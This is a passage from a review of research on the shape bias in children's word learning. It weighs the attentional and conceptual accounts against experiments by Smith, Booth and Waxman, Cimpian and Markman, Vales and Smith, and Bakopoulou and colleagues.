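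The verbs also had an immediate effect. Yoshida, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Competition between linguistic cues and perceptual cues in children's categorization*, taught 60 Japanese-speaking children new names in sentences with "iru" or "aru". The verb made no difference when the object had eyes, or when it was angular and looked nothing like an animal. When it had ambiguous limbs, children who heard "iru" required a match in both shape and texture, while children who heard "aru" required a match only in shape.

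Spanish lets researchers test how cues compete. English speakers say "a block" or "some wood", but Spanish speakers can also use the same noun for both, saying "una madera" (literally "a wood") for the block and "algo de madera" for the material. The words around the noun, called its frame, are therefore a better guide to the speaker's meaning in Spanish than the noun or the solidity of the thing. Colunga, Smith and Michael Gasser predicted that the frame would overshadow solidity for Spanish-speaking children. The frame affected their choices more than it affected English-speaking children's, and after a mass frame such as "algo de" they chose by material even when the object was solid. The result fits the process account, though any theory in which children learn what their own grammar means would predict something similar.

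### A noun, an adjective and a spotlight

Smith, Jones and Landau tested competition between cues more directly in 1992. They introduced an object with either a noun frame ("This is a riff") or an adjective frame ("This is a riff one"), and varied how much its colour stood out. Children know more nouns than adjectives and learn them earlier, so the noun frame should be the stronger cue. With a dull olive green object, children extended the word by shape after either frame. With a glittery silver-gold one, they extended it by shape after the noun frame but by colour after the adjective frame. When the experimenters also shone a spotlight on the glitter, children often extended the word by colour even after the noun frame.

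The adjective frame directed children to colour only with help from the glitter, and the noun frame outweighed the glitter but not always the spotlight. A spotlight does not change what a noun means, so a child applying a rule about nouns should have ignored it. The process account explains these results more easily because it predicts that grammar and glitter affect the same process. Someone who believes in such rules could still argue that the light distracted the children, or that they took it as a hint about what the experimenter meant.

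Competition may also help children learn adjectives. Mintz and Gleitman found that three-year-olds were better at learning that "stoof" meant a texture when they heard "a stoof elephant" than when they heard "a stoof one". They thought the noun helped by making the grammar clearer. Yoshida and Hanania (2007) proposed in *Attentional Highlighting as a Mechanism behind Early Word Learning* that the familiar word "elephant" shifts attention away from the familiar shape and towards whatever is new about the toy. To remove the grammatical help, they scrambled the sentence to say, "This is an elephant red stoof." Two-year-olds still chose by texture more often than chance. They did not do so after hearing "a stoof one", or in a second experiment where "red" was left out.

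Three-year-olds failed with the scrambled sentence, and Yoshida and Hanania concede that this does not fit their hypothesis. By that age, children seem to need the grammar. When Smith and colleagues described the study in 2010, they left out the three-year-olds, although that result suggests that shifts of attention explain early adjective learning better than later adjective learning.

### Stories about a dax

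In 1996, Smith, Jones and Landau suggested that a "dumb attentional mechanism", one that uses only some of the available information and no deliberate strategy, might explain how children extend names. Booth and Waxman (2002) set out to refute this in *Word learning is 'smart'*. They showed 24 three-year-olds the same wooden objects, which had no eyes, and told half of the children stories that described the objects as animate. A dax had a mommy and daddy who gave it hugs and kisses, or it was hungry and found candy bars in the forest. The other children heard that an astronaut had made the dax for a special job, or that a man called Danny used it to fix something.

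The experimenter then showed each child objects that differed from the dax only in size, only in texture or only in shape, and asked whether each was another dax. Children who had heard an artifact story accepted a different texture 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after an animate story. Both groups almost always accepted a different size but accepted a different shape less than half the time.

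Booth and Waxman next glued eyes on the objects and told the artifact stories to 12 more children, who accepted a different texture 96 percent of the time. The story seemed to outweigh the eyes. But Booth and Waxman did not test children on the objects with eyes and no story. They assumed, based on earlier research with similar objects, that eyes alone would have made children attend to texture.

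Smith, Jones and colleagues (2003) replied in *Whose DAM account?* that the animate stories were full of words associated with animals, and that such words are themselves cues. They wrote that they had always counted language among the influences on attention, and that the experiment did not test whether the shift was automatic. They added that if concepts turn out to consist of learned associations, the two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels.

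In their rejoinder, *Bringing theories of word learning in line with the evidence*, Booth and Waxman (2003) called this "terminological sleight of hand". They argued that the cues Smith's group had studied were mostly grammatical, whereas children learned from the stories what sort of thing the dax was. They quoted a 1998 paper in which Landau, Smith and Jones had described the mechanism as "immune to influences from general world knowledge". They also pointed out that a similar manipulation had failed in the 2001 study by Yoshida and colleagues, where English-speaking children made the same choices whether they heard that an object with ambiguous limbs "wants to stay here" or "goes here".

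The 2001 study gives each side some support. Calling the object "he" or "she" instead of "it" made English-speaking children attend to texture as well as shape. But when Yoshida and colleagues introduced a clearly angular object as if it were a visiting friend, only the Japanese-speaking children treated it as an animal. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2003 that this research had already predicted and obtained Booth and Waxman's results. That is only partly true, because words changed children's choices in the 2001 study but did not outweigh the effect of eyes on the object.

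The wording of Booth and Waxman's stories is a problem for the simplest version of the reply. In the animate stories, the dax is always "it". "She", "her", "he" and "his" occur only in the artifact stories, where they refer to the astronaut and Danny. If these words directed attention just by being present, the artifact stories should also have drawn some attention to texture. The children seem to have kept track of which facts were about the dax. Smith and her co-authors could treat a whole phrase, such as "this dax is hungry", as the cue, but such a cue would include much of what Booth and Waxman mean by conceptual information.

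The experiment therefore counts against any account that relies only on visible features and isolated words, but it cannot distinguish the effect of a concept from that of a rich enough set of associations. Booth and Waxman do not explain how a concept directs attention, and Smith and her co-authors do not specify in advance which phrases count as cues. Booth and Waxman suggest comparing models in which eyes influence the choice directly with models in which eyes do so by activating a concept. That would be a fairer test because both sides would have to make specific claims.

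### Is the shape bias an artifact of the test?

Cimpian and Markman argued in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005) that experimenters had created the shape bias by offering children only poor options. In one earlier study, children learned a new name for a carrot and then had to choose another object with the same name. The options included a nail, which has the same shape, and a potato, which is also a vegetable. A preschooler may not realize that carrots and potatoes belong together, and so picks the nail for lack of a better option.

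Cimpian and Markman tested three- to five-year-olds with photographs of familiar objects. When the objects had simple shapes and appeared alone, children chose the shape match 71 percent of the time. When the shapes were more complex or the objects appeared in a natural setting, they chose it about half the time, as expected from guessing. In four further experiments, the same-category option was either another object of the same everyday kind, such as a differently shaped clock, or a member of a broader category, such as another vegetable. In two of these, children could also choose a blank piece of paper to say that neither object had the name.

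| Same-category option | Blank paper offered | Chose shape match | Chose same category | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everyday kind | No | 28% | 72% | – |
| Same everyday kind | Yes | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Broader category | No | 74% | 26% | – |
| Broader category | Yes | 27% | 15% | 59% |

These results make it hard to believe that preschoolers think a word for a carrot also covers nails. They are less informative about objects a child has never seen, which are the main concern of the process account. Kucker and colleagues report that children rely on shape more for new categories than for well-known ones, and describe the shape bias as a first guess about what a name covers. Forced choices also cannot fully explain why children rely on shape. The children in Booth and Waxman's experiment could reject every object, yet after an artifact story they accepted 92 percent of the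 objects that differed in texture and only 48 percent of those that differed in shape.

In a 2006 reply to Cimpian and Markman, Smith and Samuelson restated the attentional account's claims and their interpretation of the disputed data. They traced the disagreement to whether cognition is separate from perceiving and acting. That helps explain why the two sides interpret the same results differently, but it gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

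In a 2019 review, Kucker and colleagues treated the effects of procedure as evidence about how children learn. Smith and several of her collaborators co-wrote the review, so it is not independent. It reports that children extend names for deformable things by shape when they must pick one object, but by shape or material when they can say yes or no to each. A warm-up game with a rubber duck makes children more likely to choose by shape later, and one with modelling dough makes them more likely to choose by material. Sixteen-month-olds choose by material more often in a highchair, where they usually encounter messy foods.

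An account based on learned cues can explain all of this, but if anything in the room can be a cue, the account can explain almost any effect of procedure after the fact. Kucker and colleagues also acknowledge that the first shape-bias experiment had too few children and too little statistical power by today's standards.

Smith and colleagues admit that none of the word-learning experiments they review shows unambiguously that attention is responsible, because each one records only the child's final choice. A child could choose the same object because a word had drawn her attention to its shape, or because she had looked at everything equally and then decided that shape was what mattered. This is the main limitation of the experiments, and testing more children or using better statistics would not remove it.

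## What children's looking and searching show

Smith and colleagues proposed experiments that would measure attention before a child chooses anything. In one, a child would hear a count-noun frame such as "this is a dax" and then search a crowded display for the item that differs from the rest. If the frame directs her attention to shape, it should help her find an item with an odd shape but not one with an odd texture. Another would test whether the frame makes her better at telling similar shapes apart, but not similar textures. In both, she only has to see a difference, not decide what the word means, so a rule about names that she applies when picking an object would not easily explain the results.

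These are micro-level measures, because they record how quickly a child looks at or detects something, whereas macro-level measures record only her final choice. Smith and colleagues also called for studies of children's cued attention outside word learning, since most of the evidence came from adults. They did not expect children to behave exactly as adults do. Earlier experiments suggested that the ability to follow learned cues develops more slowly than the tendency to look at a flashing light, and that children have particular trouble overriding misleading cues.

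### Highlighting in preschool children

Highlighting is the adult result that the 2010 paper relies on most, but it is hard to find in children. Yoshida and Burling report that Anders Winman and colleagues found it in only a third of the eight- and nine-year-olds they tested. Those children had to learn which symptoms went with which disease, and Yoshida and Burling suspect the task was too hard.

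Burling and Yoshida (2011), in *A Developmental Perspective on Order and Learning*, used an easier task. Children watched two pictures, such as a hat and an apple, move together towards an animal. Later, one of these pictures appeared with a new picture, and the pair moved towards a different animal. Adults showed both parts of the usual effect. They chose the first animal when they saw the shared picture alone, and the second when they saw the two unshared pictures together.

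Each age group showed only half of the pattern. Five-year-olds chose the first animal for the shared picture but had no reliable preference when they saw the two unshared pictures. Three- and four-year-olds, who needed more training, chose the second animal for the two unshared pictures but had no reliable preference when they saw the shared picture alone. Yoshida and Burling suggest that younger children are drawn to whatever is new, while older ones can go back and work out what each earlier picture predicted.

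These results show that the order of learning matters to young children, but they are weak evidence that children shift attention as adults do. The three- and four-year-olds had not learned what the unshared picture from the first phase predicted on its own. When they saw it beside the later picture, they may have chosen the second animal because the later picture was the only one they knew anything about. The five-year-olds may simply have preferred what they learned first.

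Yoshida and her colleagues also looked for a link between attention and word learning in individual three-year-olds. The children learned new adjectives, and in a separate game they fed a hungry fish by touching its mouth while ignoring the fish on either side, which sometimes faced the other way. Performance on the two tasks was related, which fits the idea that learning an adjective requires control of attention, although generally more mature children might do better at both.

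### Finding a bed among couches

Vales and Smith (2015), in *Words, shape, visual search and visual working memory in 3-year-old children*, came closer to the proposed search test, but used familiar nouns and did not compare shape with texture. They tested 163 three-year-olds in four experiments. In the first, 32 children each looked for a single target on a touchscreen, such as a red bed among green beds and red couches. Every trial began with a one-second view of the target, and half the children also heard its name, "bed". The name did not distinguish the red bed from the green ones, and the children had just seen the target. Even so, with two distractors on the screen, children who heard the name touched the target in an average of 2,721 milliseconds, compared with 3,495 for those who did not.

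Any sound might have made the children more alert, so the second experiment replaced the name with the word "go". The 16 children who did well enough for Vales and Smith to analyse their search times were no faster than children who had heard nothing, so a general alerting effect cannot explain the benefit of the name. Another 11 children touched the wrong picture on most trials, a higher proportion than in the first experiment. "Go" may be an unusually confusing word to hear before a search, though, because it tells a child to act.

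In the third experiment, all the pictures were red and differed only in shape. Some of the 64 children looked for a target among things with a similar outline, and others among things with a different one. The table shows average search times with the fewest distractors (two in the first two experiments and three in the third) and how much time each further distractor added.

| Experiment | Before the search | Time with fewest distractors (ms) | Added per distractor (ms) |
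|---|---|---|---|
| 1: beds and couches | Picture | 3,495 | 212 |
| 1: beds and couches | Picture and name | 2,721 | 233 |
| 2: beds and couches | Picture and "go" | 3,600 | 223 |
| 3: similar shapes | Picture | 3,849 | 160 |
| 3: similar shapes | Picture and name | 3,281 | 168 |
| 3: different shapes | Picture | 3,898 | 39 |
| 3: different shapes | Picture and name | 2,476 | 108 |

Names made the children faster overall but did not reduce the extra search time for each added distractor. In the group with different shapes, this extra time seemed to increase, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The similarity of the shapes changed the extra time per distractor but not the part of the search time that stays the same however many distractors there are.

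Vales and Smith explain this through visual working memory, which briefly holds what a person has just seen. They suggest that a child who hears no name looks at one item after another until something reminds her of the target, while a child who hears the name takes in the target's shape better during the preview and keeps it active in memory, so that it guides her eyes to the matching item. Their fourth experiment tested whether seeing the target repeatedly would have the same effect. With three distractors, children who heard the name took 2,775 milliseconds in the first half of the session, and the others took 3,284. In the second half, the times were 2,839 and 2,918. The children who heard no name had caught up, as expected if repeated views slowly build the strong memory that a name produces at once. This evidence is fairly thin, because naming had no reliable effect over the whole session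 and the conclusion depends on the difference between the two halves.

The idea that a name helps a child take in the target fits the search times better than the idea that it guides her eyes. If her memory of the bed drew her gaze to it, she should look at fewer distractors before finding it, and each extra one should slow her less. A name that helped before the search began would instead shorten every search by the same amount, however many distractors there were. Vales and Smith say that their results do not justify strong conclusions and that the next step is to record where children look.

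The experiments also test only part of the 2010 proposal. A three-year-old has often heard "bed" while seeing beds, so the word can bring a particular shape to mind. "Dax" cannot do this the first time she hears it, so the naming phrase would have to direct her attention to shape in general. Vales and Smith suggest that children who know enough object names may become better at taking in shape even when the name is new, but they did not test this. All four results are also compatible with the conceptual account, since a concept of beds presumably includes what beds look like.

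A follow-up, *When a word is worth more than a picture* (Vales and Smith, 2018), compared a name alone with a picture alone. The 52 three-year-olds were about equally fast and accurate in the two conditions. When they responded quickly, however, those who had heard the name were more often right, while those who had seen the picture did better when they took longer. Vales and Smith conclude that a word brings to mind what distinguishes a kind of thing from others, whereas a picture also includes details that don't help. The children set their own pace, so the fast responses may have come from different children or easier trials in each condition. A strict time limit would have avoided this problem, but Vales and Smith thought three-year-olds would not cope with one.

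### What a new name does to looking

Carvalho, Vales and colleagues (2018), in *Novel names extend for how long preschool children sample visual information*, did use new names. They recorded the eye movements of 48 preschoolers, who first saw a pair of identical shapes. A third of the children heard a sentence without a name, such as "See this one?" Another third heard the same new name on every trial ("See this dax?"), and the rest heard a different new name each time. Two more pairs then appeared, and the children had to point to the pair whose shapes also matched each other. Carvalho and colleagues made the task very hard so that success would not affect where the children looked. The three groups pointed to the correct pair on 53 to 62 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50.

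The names made the children's looks longer. While only the first pair was on the screen, looks lasted an average of 1,065 milliseconds without a name, 1,338 with the repeated name and 1,300 with the changing names. When the other pairs appeared, the children who heard names made fewer but longer looks. But the names did not affect which pair the children looked at first, last or longest, or how they moved from one pair to another.

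A new name therefore held the children's attention without directing it to anything in particular. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that children may learn this too, because parents often point at or shake a thing while naming it, and hearing a name could become a cue to keep looking. That would be a form of cued attention, but children would look longer at whatever is in view rather than attend to shape. Names could also affect children's choices indirectly, because a child who looks at a toy for longer may notice more about its shape even if the name has not directed her attention to it.

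The experiment gave new names little opportunity to direct attention to shape, so it does not show that they fail to do so. The task was already about whether two shapes matched. An eye tracker records where a child is looking, but an object's shape and material are in the same place, so the recording does not show which of the two she is attending to. To separate them, an experimenter has to put the matching shape on one object and the matching material on another, as in the name generalization task.

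### Filming toddlers as they choose

Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, filmed 66 children aged 17 to 31 months during that task. On each trial, a child first handled three new objects for about a minute. The experimenter then put two of them on either side of a small wooden stage with a camera in the middle, one matching the third object in shape and the other in material. She held up the third object and said, "This is my zup; can you get your zup?" Coders recorded frame by frame where the child looked before and after the name.

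Bakopoulou and colleagues considered three hypotheses. If a new name directs attention to shape, children should look equally at the two objects before they hear the name and then quickly look at the shape match. If the name prompts them to compare the objects and apply what they know about kinds of things, they should look back and forth more after hearing it. If toddlers attend to the shape of solid things whether or not anyone names them, they should favour the shape match from the start.

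The main analyses, which covered 55 of the children, did not support the last hypothesis. The children had handled the two objects equally during the first minute and looked at them equally before the name. After the name, they looked more at the object they went on to choose. Where they looked after the name, but not before it, strongly predicted their choice.

After hearing the name, children who could say more nouns looked sooner at one of the two objects, switched between them less and chose faster. Those who could say 94 or more nouns chose the shape match on 72 percent of trials. Those who could say fewer chose it on 60 percent, which was still reliably more than chance. Bakopoulou and colleagues conclude that a new name directs the attention of children with large vocabularies, while it may lead the others to compare the objects more deliberately.

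Bakopoulou and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra comparison. The children may have been working out what kind of thing each object was before deciding which one the name fitted, much as the conceptual account describes. Or they may have had trouble keeping the objects in working memory and looked again to refresh it, which would involve no reasoning about kinds. The film cannot show which is right. A simpler possibility is that children with fewer nouns switched more because they took longer to choose and so had more time to switch, since the researchers counted each child's total switches between objects, not switches per second.

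The quick looks of the other children can also be interpreted in more than one way. When children with many nouns chose the material match, they looked at it quickly. If the name simply directed them to shape, they should have looked at the shape match first and then changed their minds. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so a quick look could mean that a child had already decided, by whatever means. The result counts against slow, visible comparison in these children, but a child could also apply a concept quickly.

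Vocabulary is also hard to separate from age, because the two correlated at .82. Vocabulary predicted the children's choices slightly better than age did, but older toddlers may look and reach faster for reasons unrelated to nouns. As in the earlier vocabulary studies, attention could also affect noun learning, and Bakopoulou and colleagues suspect that each helps the other.

Bakopoulou and colleagues left three children with small vocabularies for their age out of the main analyses because earlier studies had found that such children often generalize names differently. These children chose by shape on 86 percent of trials on average, more than either of the other groups. One of them, a 23-month-old boy who said no nouns yet according to his parent, did so on 94 percent. With all three included, the link between vocabulary and choosing by shape was no longer statistically significant (p =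 .061), although children with more nouns still looked sooner and switched less. The three also tended to look at the shape match before they heard the name, so something other than the name may have directed them to it.

Every trial in the experiment included a name followed immediately by a request to choose an object, so the change in looking could be a response to the request. Filming the same children when the experimenter holds up an object and says only "Can you get one like this?" would show how much of the change depends on the name.
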